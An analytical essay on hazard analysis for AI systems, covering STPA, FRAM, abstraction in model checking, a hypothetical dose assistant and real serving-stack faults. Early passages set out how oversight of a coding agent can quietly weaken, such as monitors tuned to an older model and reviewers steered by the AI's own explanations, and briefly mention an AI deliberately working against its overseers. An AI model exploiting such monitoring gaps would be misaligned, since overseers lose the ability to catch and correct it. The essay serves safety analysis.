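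Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named safety officer can authorise temporary use of an AI before a full audit, but they find no one with matching authority to cut its use back. Their own table makes the gap look narrower, because it gives the same officer decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. There is still no named person who can pull back an AI already in use when something seems wrong.

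These are all gaps in what companies publish. A company may well have an internal owner for each task, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. An outside analyst can show that the public account is incomplete, and the company can respond by naming the owner.

### Safeguards that weaken without failing

The third method in the study is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Hollnagel described in a 2012 book. Analysts using FRAM represent work as linked activities and examine how ordinary variations in those activities could combine to cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues use six activities: developing software with the agent, generating the code, integrating it, monitoring the agent, providing infrastructure and setting policies. The last two form the background.

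They describe four ways in which oversight could get worse while everyone does a reasonable job:

- **Controls drift together.** Staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the same review rules as the volume of code grows. The same pressures act on every safeguard, so they all loosen at once.
- **A new AI arrives overnight.** The monitors remain tuned to the old one.
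- **The AI's work becomes the standard.** Its code, tests and documentation accumulate until reviewers are judging new output against its earlier output.
- **Explanations steer reviewers.** The AI submits its code with a rationale, and reviewers check that the two agree when they should be judging the code on its own merits.

They dropped two further patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it was a matter of ordinary software quality management.

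A model with six activities is also coarse, so these patterns support the case for coarse drawings in general. They are harder to see in an STPA control structure, where every arrow stays in place even as the safeguards behind it weaken. STPA analysts can catch some of this in the fourth step. In one of the study's loss scenarios, for example, repeated false alarms make a controller slow to respond to a real one. But analysts have to remember to ask how a loop changes over time, because the drawing does not show such changes.

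FRAM is meant for people who can watch how work is actually done, and public documents mostly describe how it is supposed to be done. Carlucci and colleagues state that they have no operational data and have not confirmed that any of their hazards or patterns occurs in practice, so they decline to rank the findings by severity or likelihood. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it would not cover an AI that deliberately worked against its overseers. A company would therefore do best to use the findings as a list of things to check against its own records.

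### Requirements that bind every implementation

Reversing the rightsizer's unsafe control action gives the requirement that the rightsizer must not lower a quota below what the service currently needs. Falzone and Treynor Sloss point out that engineers can use such a requirement in designs and test plans. The requirement applies whether the rightsizer is a simple rule, a learned component or a person with a spreadsheet, and it still applies if the program is rewritten. The coding-agent study has a similar requirement, that oversight must be able to detect and stop a dangerous action before the AI can complete it, which still applies if a company replaces its monitor with a better one.

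This is the most solid of the four premises, but it is easy to infer too much from it. A requirement rules out designs that violate it, but a design that meets it can still introduce problems the requirement doesn't identify. The waiting period at Google met a sensible requirement, that people should have time to correct a bad quota. It also created the need for a message to those people, and nobody had provided one. Engineers can therefore apply a coarse requirement to the implementation, but they have to analyse the implementation again for problems it adds. Inference from the coarse model to the implementation is also valid only if the model allows for everything the real system can do.

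Some coarse requirements are too vague to constrain anyone. Reversing H-2 gives the requirement that the AI's output undergo "effective independent verification" before the company uses it. The public documents describe AI reviewers that screen code before human reviewers see it. Readers can't tell from the three-controller drawing whether a reviewer from the same family of AIs as the agent would count as independent, because the drawing has no box for the reviewer and doesn't show what the reviewer and the agent share.

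### How thoroughly analysts can examine a small drawing

Software engineers often work from diagrams of how data moves between programs. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that looking at one with more than 100 nodes is overwhelming. Holthaus shows a simpler one with 33 boxes and asks where an engineer would start looking for flaws. He says a typical control structure for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes.

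A coarse model takes less work to analyze, partly because it leaves out detail and partly because the analysis asks the same few questions about each control action. In the coding-agent study, seven control actions and four types of unsafe control action give a table of 28 cells, which a small team can fill in over a few sittings. Carlucci and colleagues list 22 unsafe control actions, since some cells contain two entries and others none.

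Drawing only a few boxes does not prevent omissions, however. The analysts list no unsafe timing for replacing the AI's output with a trusted answer, though a replacement that comes after someone has used the harmful output seems an obvious candidate. They also trace the late stop command to three hazards but not to H-6, an AI that outpaces its overseers, which seems to fit it best. They say their analysis covers only a subset of what a full application would produce. Still, a reader can find these omissions in minutes, which is an argument for small drawings.

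The fourth step produced much more material than the third. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model propose loss scenarios for every unsafe control action, and it produced about 250, more than 11 per action. They found these far too granular for such a simple structure. A separate instance of the language model then grouped them into general scenarios. They report approximately 30, though the published table has 35. So even a diagram with three controllers can lead to more scenarios than analysts want to handle.

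Carlucci and colleagues report that they checked the scenarios, and they warn that using a language model can skew which ones analysts consider. Checking is better at catching bad scenarios than missing ones, because a person reading 250 scenarios can strike out the implausible ones but has no list of those the model failed to propose. The model also suggested some of the links and patterns in the FRAM analysis. Carlucci and colleagues recommend treating the results as candidates, which seems right.

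Small analyses can take little work. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes one such analysis, of a programme that selects training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, roughly 50 hours of work in total. They called the result accurate but "not exhaustive".

### Different analysts draw different structures

Losses, boundaries, controllers and groups of scenarios all depend on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly arrive at different structures and hazards. Their own STPA has three controllers and their STECA has 15, although both draw on largely the same sources. The two methods have different purposes, so the counts do not conflict, but they show that the number of controllers depends on the analysis as well as the company.

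Mylius started from 18 hazards for his research agent, compared with eight in the later study, and his control actions are numbered up to at least 24, compared with seven. Some of the difference comes from his scenario, which he based on a published safety argument that specifies more of the safeguards. He also drew the team responsible for stopping the agent and the software layer around the agent as separate controllers.

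Carlucci and colleagues reply that qualitative methods normally involve judgement, and that STPA makes those judgements auditable. Auditability helps someone who wants to challenge a particular box, but it does not show how many hazards a company would miss by relying on one team. To find out, several teams would have to analyse the same system separately and compare their lists, which Carlucci and colleagues did not attempt.

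Experience at Google suggests that a coarse control structure, though quick to read, takes considerable skill to draw, in large part because choosing the level of abstraction is difficult. When Holthaus and his colleagues taught control structures in a two-day workshop, one of the main problems was getting participants to draw controllers at a level of abstraction that made the analysis useful. Each of the seven participants had brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give good advice. In later workshops that covered all the steps of STPA, participants enjoyed the training but mostly did not go on to apply the method to their own systems.

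### Success stories and comparisons with other methods

Advocates of STPA for AI rely most directly on the success of an early trial at Google, which Falzone and Thomas reported in 2021. According to Mylius, two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months, found defects, and concluded that an analysis done in advance "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a counterfactual judgement by people who already knew about the incidents. Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook* and reviewed Mylius's paper.

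Later accounts describe wider use. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that analyses taking engineer-weeks each found hundreds of scenarios, and say that Google fixed problems before they caused outages. In *STPA for Software Systems* (2025), Klein, Holthaus and Barroso say that Google applied the method to dozens of critical internal systems over five years, including in investigations of past incidents. Google presumably finds the method useful if it has kept using it for that long. But these accounts come from the people who run the programme, and neither Holthaus nor Falzone and Treynor Sloss report how many scenarios proved harmless or what Google's older reviews would have found in the same time. Google has also adapted the method to make it more practical for commercial software, according to its podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, so its results may not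 carry over to STPA as the handbook describes it.

Comparisons on a single system are more informative. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry, compared methods on a high pressure coolant injection system, which supplies emergency cooling water to a nuclear reactor. According to *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on STPA, the study was blind and tested which methods could identify an accident. Blinding removes the hindsight that affects Google's pilot, because analysts cannot steer towards an accident they do not know about.

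EPRI also sponsored a broader comparison of six approaches for digital controls in nuclear plants, which Torok, Geddes and Blanchard presented to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC record, they concluded that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several. The four main methods were STPA, event trees (which follow an initial event forward to its possible outcomes), and two forms of failure modes and effects analysis. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA found everything the older methods found, but both could be right if the methods fell short in different ways. The EPRI work was about modelling digital controls in probabilistic risk assessments, which need likelihood estimates that STPA does not supply.

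Regulators and research institutes have shown interest in STPA but have not settled the matter. VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, reviewed STPA, fault trees, failure modes analysis and one other method in 2014, but compared them only briefly. In a separate document, the NRC lists ways in which STPA could simplify its own guidance on digital controls. The NRC also notes that the participants who knew other methods had already dealt with those methods' limitations, so they may have been more open than most to an alternative.

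Even if STPA clearly outperformed the older methods, that would not prove that its coarse drawings were the reason, because it also differs from them in its starting point and in the questions analysts ask. The EPRI comparison bears most directly on the level of detail, because its two forms of failure modes analysis work at different levels. EPRI's researchers kept both the functional form, which starts from effects on the plant and works back to their causes, and the design form, which works upwards from the failure modes of specific components once the analysts know what equipment the plant will use.

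## When a coarse model misleads

A coarse diagram of a system is useful if it leads analysts to a real hazard, whatever else it leaves out. A search that finds no hazard is harder to interpret, because the system may be free of the hazard or the diagram may lack the detail to reveal it.

For programs and circuits, computer scientists can say exactly when a result from a simplified model carries over to the original. In program verification, they try to prove that a design can never do some specified wrong thing. Most designs have too many states to check one by one, so they check a simplified version. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) sets out a general theory of such simplifications. For example, one simplification discards the size of every number in a program and keeps only its sign. The product of two negative numbers is still known to be positive, but the sum of a positive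 and a negative number could be positive, negative or zero, so a cautious analysis has to allow for all three.

Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, applied the idea to systems that move from one state to another. One circuit they checked has more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

### When "no hazard found" means no hazard

A state describes the system at one moment, for example which patient the pump serves and how fast the drug is flowing. A transition is a step from one state to another. A coarse model merges many real states into one, and h(s) is the coarse state that contains the real state s. R(s, t) means that the real system can step from s to t, and R′ means the same for the coarse model. B is the set of hazardous real states, and B′ is the set of coarse states that the analysts count as hazardous. The coarse model can rule out a hazard if it meets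 two conditions:

- *Transition condition:* if R(s, t), then R′(h(s), h(t)). Every step that the real system can take has a counterpart in the coarse model. Every real starting state also needs a coarse starting state.
- *Hazard condition:* if s ∈ B, then h(s) ∈ B′. Every hazardous real state belongs to a coarse state that the analysts count as hazardous.

Suppose the real system can go from a starting state s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on to a hazardous state sₙ. By the transition condition, the coarse model can go from h(s₀) through h(s₁), h(s₂) and so on to h(sₙ), which is hazardous by the hazard condition. So if no path in the coarse model leads to a hazard, no path in the real system does either.

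The transition condition comes from Clarke, Grumberg and Long's definition of an abstract model. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues use a stricter version of the hazard condition in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003). They merge two states only if the states agree on every elementary statement in the property to be proved. If "the rate is within the limit" is one of those statements, a hazardous state can never be merged with a harmless one. The looser version allows the merger as long as the analysts count the merged state as hazardous, which leads to false alarms.

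The coarse model can raise false alarms because neither condition stops it from doing things that the real system cannot. Clarke and colleagues also describe an exact kind of abstraction that avoids false alarms, but in their experience it allows very little simplification. According to *Abstract Interpretation*, an online introduction to the field, nobody can build a tool that always finishes, never misses an error and never raises a false alarm. Engineers have come close for particular families of programs.

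The guarantee covers statements about what happens on every path, such as "the rate never exceeds the limit", but not statements that some path exists, such as "the clinician can stop the infusion". A coarse model may have a step from "running" to "stopped" because the clinician can stop a pump that is online. If "running" also includes pumps that have lost their connection, the model shows a step that those pumps cannot take.

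The guarantee also covers only the property someone wrote down. In 1994, Clarke and colleagues checked a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers by keeping only the remainders after division by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32, which together are enough to identify any 16-bit result. But a circuit that always reported an overflow would also have passed this check, so they needed another abstraction, based on the number of bits in each value, to rule that out. Similarly, an assistant that never drafts a dose would satisfy the requirement "never draft too much".

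### A hazardous state hidden by a missing unit

Suppose the dose assistant normally drafts 2 micrograms of the blood thinner per kilogram of body weight per minute, and the upper limit is 2.5. For a patient of 80 kilograms, the normal rate is 160 micrograms per minute and the limit is 200. An analyst builds a coarse model that keeps the number in the dose field but drops the unit. The model therefore merges a dose in micrograms with the same number of milligrams, which is a thousand times as much:

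| Real state | What the patient receives | Hazardous? | Coarse state | Counted as hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | Nothing yet, while the clinician reviews the draft | No | "Not started" | No |
| s₁ | 160 micrograms per minute | No | "160" | No |
| s₂ | 160 milligrams per minute | Yes | "160" | No |

The real system can go from s₀ to s₁, or from s₀ to s₂ if some program confuses the units. The model represents both steps as the same transition, from "Not started" to "160", so it meets the transition condition. It fails the hazard condition because s₂ is in B but h(s₂), which is "160", is not in B′. A search of the model therefore reaches "160" without finding a hazard.

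The analyst could count "160" as hazardous, but then every normal dose would raise an alarm. Adding the unit would separate s₁ from s₂. A third option is to drop the number as well and keep only "within the limits" and "outside the limits". That model has less detail than the one with the number, but it meets the hazard condition because it separates the hazardous states from the safe ones.

Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, uses coarse values to analyze an automatic train door. His variable "emergency" covers fire, smoke and toxic gas, because all three require passengers to get out. Train speed needs only two values, stopped and moving. However, he requires the values to cover every possibility. "Door open" and "door closed" leave out a partly open door, which is easy to overlook.

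### A transition hidden by a shared cache

A cache stores recent results so that a program doesn't have to fetch them again. Suppose the program that gathers patient records caches each patient's weight under the bed number and doesn't clear it when a new patient arrives. A 120-kilogram patient leaves, and a 60-kilogram patient takes the same bed. The new patient's normal rate is 120 micrograms per minute, and their limit is 150.

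| State | Situation | Hazardous? |
|---|---|---|
| r₀ | The clinician has requested a dose for the new patient. | No |
| r₁ | The assistant has drafted 120 micrograms per minute, based on 60 kilograms. | No |
| r₂ | The pump delivers 120 micrograms per minute. | No |
| r₃ | The assistant has drafted 240 micrograms per minute, based on the cached 120 kilograms. | No |
| r₄ | The pump delivers 240 micrograms per minute. | Yes |

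The real system has two paths, r₀ → r₁ → r₂ and r₀ → r₃ → r₄, with the clinician's approval in the last step of each. The analyst's model contains all five states and correctly labels r₄ as hazardous, so it meets the hazard condition. But the analyst does not know about the cache and assumes the assistant always uses the patient's own weight. The model therefore has no step from r₀ to r₃, so it fails the transition condition and a search from r₀ finds only r₁ and r₂.

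This model merges no states, so describing the states in more detail would not have helped. Even without knowing about the cache, the analyst could have avoided the mistake by letting the modeled assistant use any weight. Verification engineers do something similar. In one example from Clarke and colleagues, a reset signal may take either value at every step. They say this is common when the environment controls a signal or the model is too abstract to determine it. For the dose assistant, the same approach would produce an alarm, and someone would then have to show why a wrong weight could not reach the assistant.

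### Why a control structure gives no guarantee

STPA analysts similarly assume that any message along the arrows they have drawn may go wrong. They therefore keep "The clinician approves a drafted dose when it exceeds the limit for the patient's weight" in their table of unsafe control actions, whether or not anyone knows about the cache.

The analysts may miss how it could happen. If they think only of typing errors, they might recommend a check where nurses enter the weight, which a cached weight would bypass. The four-box drawing also shows only one patient, so nothing in it prompts them to ask whether one patient's data could reach another.

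Analysts tend to assume that nothing passes between two parts of a control structure if no arrow connects them. A control structure therefore allows too much behaviour in some places and too little in others. Clarke and colleagues distinguish between over-approximations, which only add behaviour, and under-approximations, which only remove it. If an over-approximation contains no error, the real system has none either, and any error in an under-approximation is also in the real system. Analysts can draw neither conclusion from a control structure, because it can both add and remove behaviour.

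They also usually have nothing precise to apply the two conditions to. Leveson and Thomas stress that a control structure is not an executable model, and that it often includes components, such as people, for which no executable model exists. It is an informal aid to search, with no list of states and no rule for which state can follow which.

When analysts find a hazard with a coarse model, they still have to check whether it can occur in the real system. In one loss scenario for the dose system, the network drops the clinician's approval and the pump continues at the old rate. Engineers might find that the pump stops and sounds an alarm when it loses its connection. That would rule out the scenario but raise a new one, in which a patient with a clot stops receiving the drug. If the analysts don't find a particular hazard, it may not exist, or their diagram may be missing the arrow that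 leads to it.

### What Thomas's formal version of STPA proves

Thomas put part of STPA into mathematical form. He writes a hazardous control action, his term for an unsafe control action, as (SC, T, CA, Co), where SC is the controller that gives the command, T is "provided" or "not provided", CA is the command, and Co is the context. An example for the dose system is (clinician, provided, approve dose, dose above the limit).

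He splits the context into variables and their values, which lets a program generate every combination. Suppose the analysts list whether the dose is below, within or above the limits, whether the patient has a clot, and whether an infusion is already running. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 contexts, and pairing each with both types gives 24 candidates for the clinician's approval. The two types do not cover timing, so the analysts must separately ask whether giving the command too early or too late would be hazardous.

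Thomas requires nine properties of a hazardous control action. His procedure guarantees eight of them, which ensure that each candidate is well formed. For example, the command must be one that this controller can give, and a context may not give the same variable two values. The ninth is that the action can cause a hazard. A program could check this only with a complete and accurate model of how every component behaves, and Thomas points out that such models typically don't exist early in development. Models of anything other than software also only approximate physical reality. He therefore leaves engineers to check the ninth property.

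He describes the engineers' task as trimming. Because the program generates every combination, its list is a superset of the real hazardous control actions, and the engineers only have to delete the harmless ones. But the program only combines items from the lists they supply, so its output is a superset only relative to those lists. If they leave out "below the limits", no candidate will describe a dose that is too low. If they leave out a whole controller, such as the safety filter, the program will generate nothing for it. The procedure is useful because it ensures that engineers don't overlook a combination of the items they listed, but it doesn't identify missing items.

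It can also prove that some requirements contradict each other. Thomas's check is

HP(H₁, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬HNP(H₂, SC, CA, Co).

HP means that giving the command in that context causes hazard H₁, and HNP means that not giving it causes hazard H₂. If both are true, the controller has no safe choice.

Thomas gives the example of a nuclear plant with a valve that can isolate the steam generator. The valve must close if a tube in the generator ruptures, because radioactive coolant then mixes with clean water. But closing it also cuts off the reactor's normal cooling, which is dangerous if the backup systems are inadequate. If a tube ruptures when the backup systems are inadequate, both closing the valve and leaving it open can cause a hazard. A program can find such a conflict in the engineers' table, but the engineers usually have to redesign something to remove it. Thomas assumes for his example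 that leaving the valve open may be best, and asks for experts to review that assumption.

Thomas does not claim to have automated the search for causes. A program can generate basic scenarios, such as a controller that receives no signal during an emergency, but people still have to explain most of them. Some causes appear only in a more detailed analysis. For example, the nuclear plant's controller cannot sense a ruptured tube directly, so it has to infer one from the water level and radioactivity. He notes that this inference can be flawed, and that analysts may find such flaws only at that level of detail. The dose assistant made a similarly flawed inference when it read "176" as 176 kilograms.

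### Fire, proximity and shared power

A control structure leaves out some effects, however detailed it is, because they are neither commands nor feedback. Leveson and Thomas note that it does not typically capture purely physical or geometric relationships, such as the distance between components or the spread of fire.

An aircraft incident in 2013 shows how a coarse model can mislead. The manufacturer had calculated that a cell in the aircraft's lithium-ion battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. If a battery malfunctioned, the environmental control system was supposed to open valves and remove the smoke. But the same malfunction shut down the unit that powered that system, so the valves could not move. This was a common-cause fault, meaning one fault that disables both a function and the safeguard meant to catch its errors. A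 control structure diagram would show an arrow from the smoke-removal system to its valves, but it could leave out the electrical link from the battery to the valves' power supply, because it only has to show commands and feedback.

Good analysts might still find the link in the fourth step by asking why the valves would fail to open. But they would need a wiring diagram to answer, because the control structure does not record which equipment shares a power supply. The dose assistant and its safety filter could have the same problem. They might be drawn as separate boxes but run on the same server, and an analyst who took the separate boxes as evidence of independence would be wrong.

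### Refining a model after a false alarm

Counterexample-guided refinement adds detail to a coarse model only where the model gives a wrong answer. Clarke and colleagues illustrate such an answer with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. They want to prove that the light always returns to red eventually, using a coarse model that merges green and yellow into "go".

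The coarse model merges green and yellow into one state, "go". The real light can step from green to yellow, so the model must be able to step from "go" to "go". It can then repeat that step forever. This path is a counterexample to the property that the light always returns to red, but the real light can't follow it.

Their method has three steps:

1. A program builds a coarse model that meets both conditions, merging only states that the design's own branching rules and the property do not distinguish.
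2. A model checker searches the coarse model. If the property holds there, it holds in the real design and the work is done. If the checker finds a counterexample, the program replays it on the real design. A replay that succeeds has found a real error.
3. If the replay gets stuck, the program splits the coarse state where that happened and returns to the second step.

For the traffic light, the replay goes from red to green to yellow and then gets stuck, because yellow can only change to red. The program therefore has to separate yellow from green. In a larger design, it would leave the rest of the model as coarse as before.

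There may be many ways to split a state, and the best split gives the smallest new model. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the best split is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it quickly in every case, so they settle for one that is good enough. They tested the method on a Fujitsu circuit design with about 350 variables and 10,000 lines of code, which two other versions of the checking software could not handle. Their tool simplified 144 of the variables, needed only three rounds of refinement, and helped them find a subtle error.

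STPA analysts can work similarly. They start with a diagram of a few boxes, find a loss scenario, and ask the engineers whether it could happen. If the answer depends on something inside a box, they add detail to that box only. Asking the engineers takes the place of the replay but is less reliable, because they may be wrong about their own system and often have no complete model to test.

The comparison fails when the coarse model omits something. A program that refines a model in this way only has to remove false alarms, because its coarse model already includes every step the real design can take. STPA analysts have no assurance that theirs does. The model without the cache produces no counterexample to replay, so it gives the analysts no reason to look inside the program that gathers records.

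Analysts can find some steps missing from a diagram by tracing a recorded incident or a log through it. For example, if a patient once received a dose based on someone else's weight, they would find no arrow for the step that supplied the weight and would know where the diagram was incomplete. But this works only for events that have already happened and been recorded.

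## Faults in the software and hardware that run the AI

AI companies and university researchers have published several incidents that analysts can trace through a drawing to find what it leaves out. The incidents involve the *serving stack*, which is the software and hardware that run a learned component and deliver its outputs, and the similar equipment that companies use for training. The four-box drawing of the dose system includes the whole serving stack in the box labelled "AI assistant". Analysts can therefore use the incidents to test whether better feedback about that box's outputs would have been enough, without showing the parts inside it.

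### Requests that went to the wrong servers

Anthropic runs its Claude language models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). In August and early September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the drop in quality to infrastructure bugs alone.

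The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system spread requests over servers increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. A user who had reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again, so some users had persistent trouble while others saw nothing unusual.

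Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the routing change.

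If a diagram shows the AI as a single box, analysts can ask what happens when an answer is poor, but the diagram doesn't prompt them to ask which server produced it. The obvious feedback at this level is a score for a sample of answers, which can be a weak signal of a server fault. Suppose, using invented figures, that a correctly configured server answers 80% of test questions correctly and a wrongly configured one answers 70%. If 0.8% of requests go to wrongly configured servers, the overall score falls by only 0.08 percentage points. The standard error of a score from n questions is about √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), so graders would need about a million answers before the fall equalled two standard errors. If 16% of requests went to those servers, they would need about 2,500. If they knew which server had produced each answer, they could score the suspect servers separately and would need only about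 85.

The company now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Based on these figures, that would catch the fault at its worst but probably not in its first weeks. To catch it early, analysts would need to draw the router and the groups of servers as separate boxes, with feedback on where each request went, but would not need to draw any chips.

### Thai characters in English answers

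The second fault was much easier to see. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its TPU servers. It caused a performance optimisation to occasionally give a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that should almost never have appeared in that context. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for about four days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week, until engineers rolled the change back on 2 September. The postmortem gives no rate for the fault, saying only that a small subset of users might have seen a Thai greeting.

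Engineers have since added tests for unexpected characters to the deployment process. Analysts who knew nothing about TPUs could have asked for these tests, because they follow from the requirement that an English question should get an English answer. But the tests catch only errors that look wrong. They would miss a similar fault that put a "6" where a "1" belonged in a drafted dose, because the sentence would still be good English.

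### How a rounding error changes a word

The third fault involved rounding. A language model produces text one token at a time. For each one, it computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The serving software then picks a token. If the "temperature" setting is zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Otherwise it draws at random, usually from the more probable ones.

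Each score comes from a long series of multiplications and additions, which chips often carry out in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. The format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the scale of the number) and only seven for the digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078125, so the chip has to round any result between the two.

Rounding makes the order of addition matter. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If a chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1 again. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

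Such differences usually have no visible effect, but they can change the answer when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one pair of runs on the same question, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The software took the most probable token each time, so the two answers diverged at that word. They could then diverge further, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next.

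Yuan and colleagues ran four language models at temperature zero in 12 configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of requests that a server processes together). On a mathematics competition, the accuracy of one model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. The competition has few questions, so a handful of changed answers moves the score a lot. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point.

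### A compiler error in token selection

Anthropic computes token probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, but part of the TPU works natively in 32 bits. The compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, converts some steps to 32 bits to save time. Two steps that should have selected the same token as most probable could then select different ones, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Engineers discovered this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

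In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code that selects tokens. They believed they had fixed the root cause of an earlier problem, so they removed the workaround for it, which had also been masking a second problem. A fast routine for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The failure also depended on which operations ran before and after the routine and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

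The company confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5. Users' complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with it. Engineers could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. The company did not give a rate for the fault. Engineers eventually fixed it by replacing the fast routine with an exact one and carrying out some more steps in 32-bit precision, which slightly reduced efficiency.

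In the dose system, the most probable next token might be "160", for 160 micrograms per minute. If the routine dropped that token, the software might pick "180", which is still below this patient's limit of 200. The clinician would see an ordinary draft, and the safety filter would let it through. An analyst who modeled the assistant as a single box could require it to draft the right dose, but could not tell that it had drafted a slightly different one.

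If analysts had drawn token selection as a separate step, they could have stated a more specific requirement, that this step must never discard the most probable token. Engineers can test that by running the same code on another kind of processor. They eventually did, and the code returned correct results on ordinary CPUs. The diagram would therefore need to show the token-selection step and note that it runs on more than one kind of chip.

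### Answers that depend on other users' requests

Batch size also affects answers when nothing is broken. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes giving a language model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

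Researchers disagree about why this happens. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines objects that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives identical bits every time, and that the operations that produce an answer seldom depend on which thread finishes first. It argues that the main cause is server load. A busy server processes more requests together, and the GPU splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation. Yuan and colleagues' measurements also fit this explanation, because batch size was one of the things they varied.

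This second explanation seems better supported. It implies that other customers' requests affect the assistant's draft, even though no content passes between customers. The four-box drawing of the control structure has no arrow for this influence, and few analysts would think to add one. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that an attacker could also use the variation to learn about a provider's hardware, batch size or load.

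This variation is not necessarily dangerous. Both birthplaces are correct, and if the hospital applies its dose limit to every draft, the limit works at any batch size. But a vendor might test the assistant on a quiet server while the hospital uses it on a busy one. After an accident, investigators who resubmitted the patient's record might get a harmless draft and wrongly conclude that the assistant had not caused the overdose.

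The variation is avoidable. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines to always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, serving 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version. Exact repetition makes checking simple. According to *DiFR* (2025), a checker who uses the same model, software and device can rerun a request once and require an identical result. This is harder in real deployments, which often mix GPU types and custom software. When an exact match is impossible, checkers can compare token probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* recommends this because the probabilities can shift before any word changes.

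Small numerical differences can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, a learned component generates outputs, and developers update it according to how well those outputs score. Often one program generates the outputs and another computes the updates, and the two round differently. In one Thinking Machines experiment, scores collapsed partway through training without a correction for this mismatch, but training went smoothly when both programs produced identical numbers.

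### Processors that compute wrongly and report nothing

In *silent data corruption*, hardware returns a wrong result without any error signal. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), by engineers at Meta, describes an early case in which a defective CPU miscalculated powers for particular values, sometimes returning a non-zero result instead of zero. The machines' logs and health reports showed no fault. To isolate the fault, the engineers had to reduce a 430,000-line test program to 60 lines.

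Silent data corruption is rare for any one chip but regular in large training runs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites reports in which Meta attributed six interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's cases were only 1.4% of its unexpected GPU interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026).

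A newer and larger record comes from ByteDance, which owns TikTok. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training, or one detected incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which fits the reports from Meta and Google, and a single GPU running continuously would have one about every 220 years. That average is misleading for a particular user, however, because the incidents recurred on the same few devices. Someone whose requests go to a faulty chip could get wrong results repeatedly.

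In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs at the same company. Ten had failed an offline stress test that used real workloads. The other 13 were found only after they crashed training or caused odd behaviour in it, such as a sudden jump in the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Engineers usually suspected the software first and sometimes spent weeks looking for a bug.

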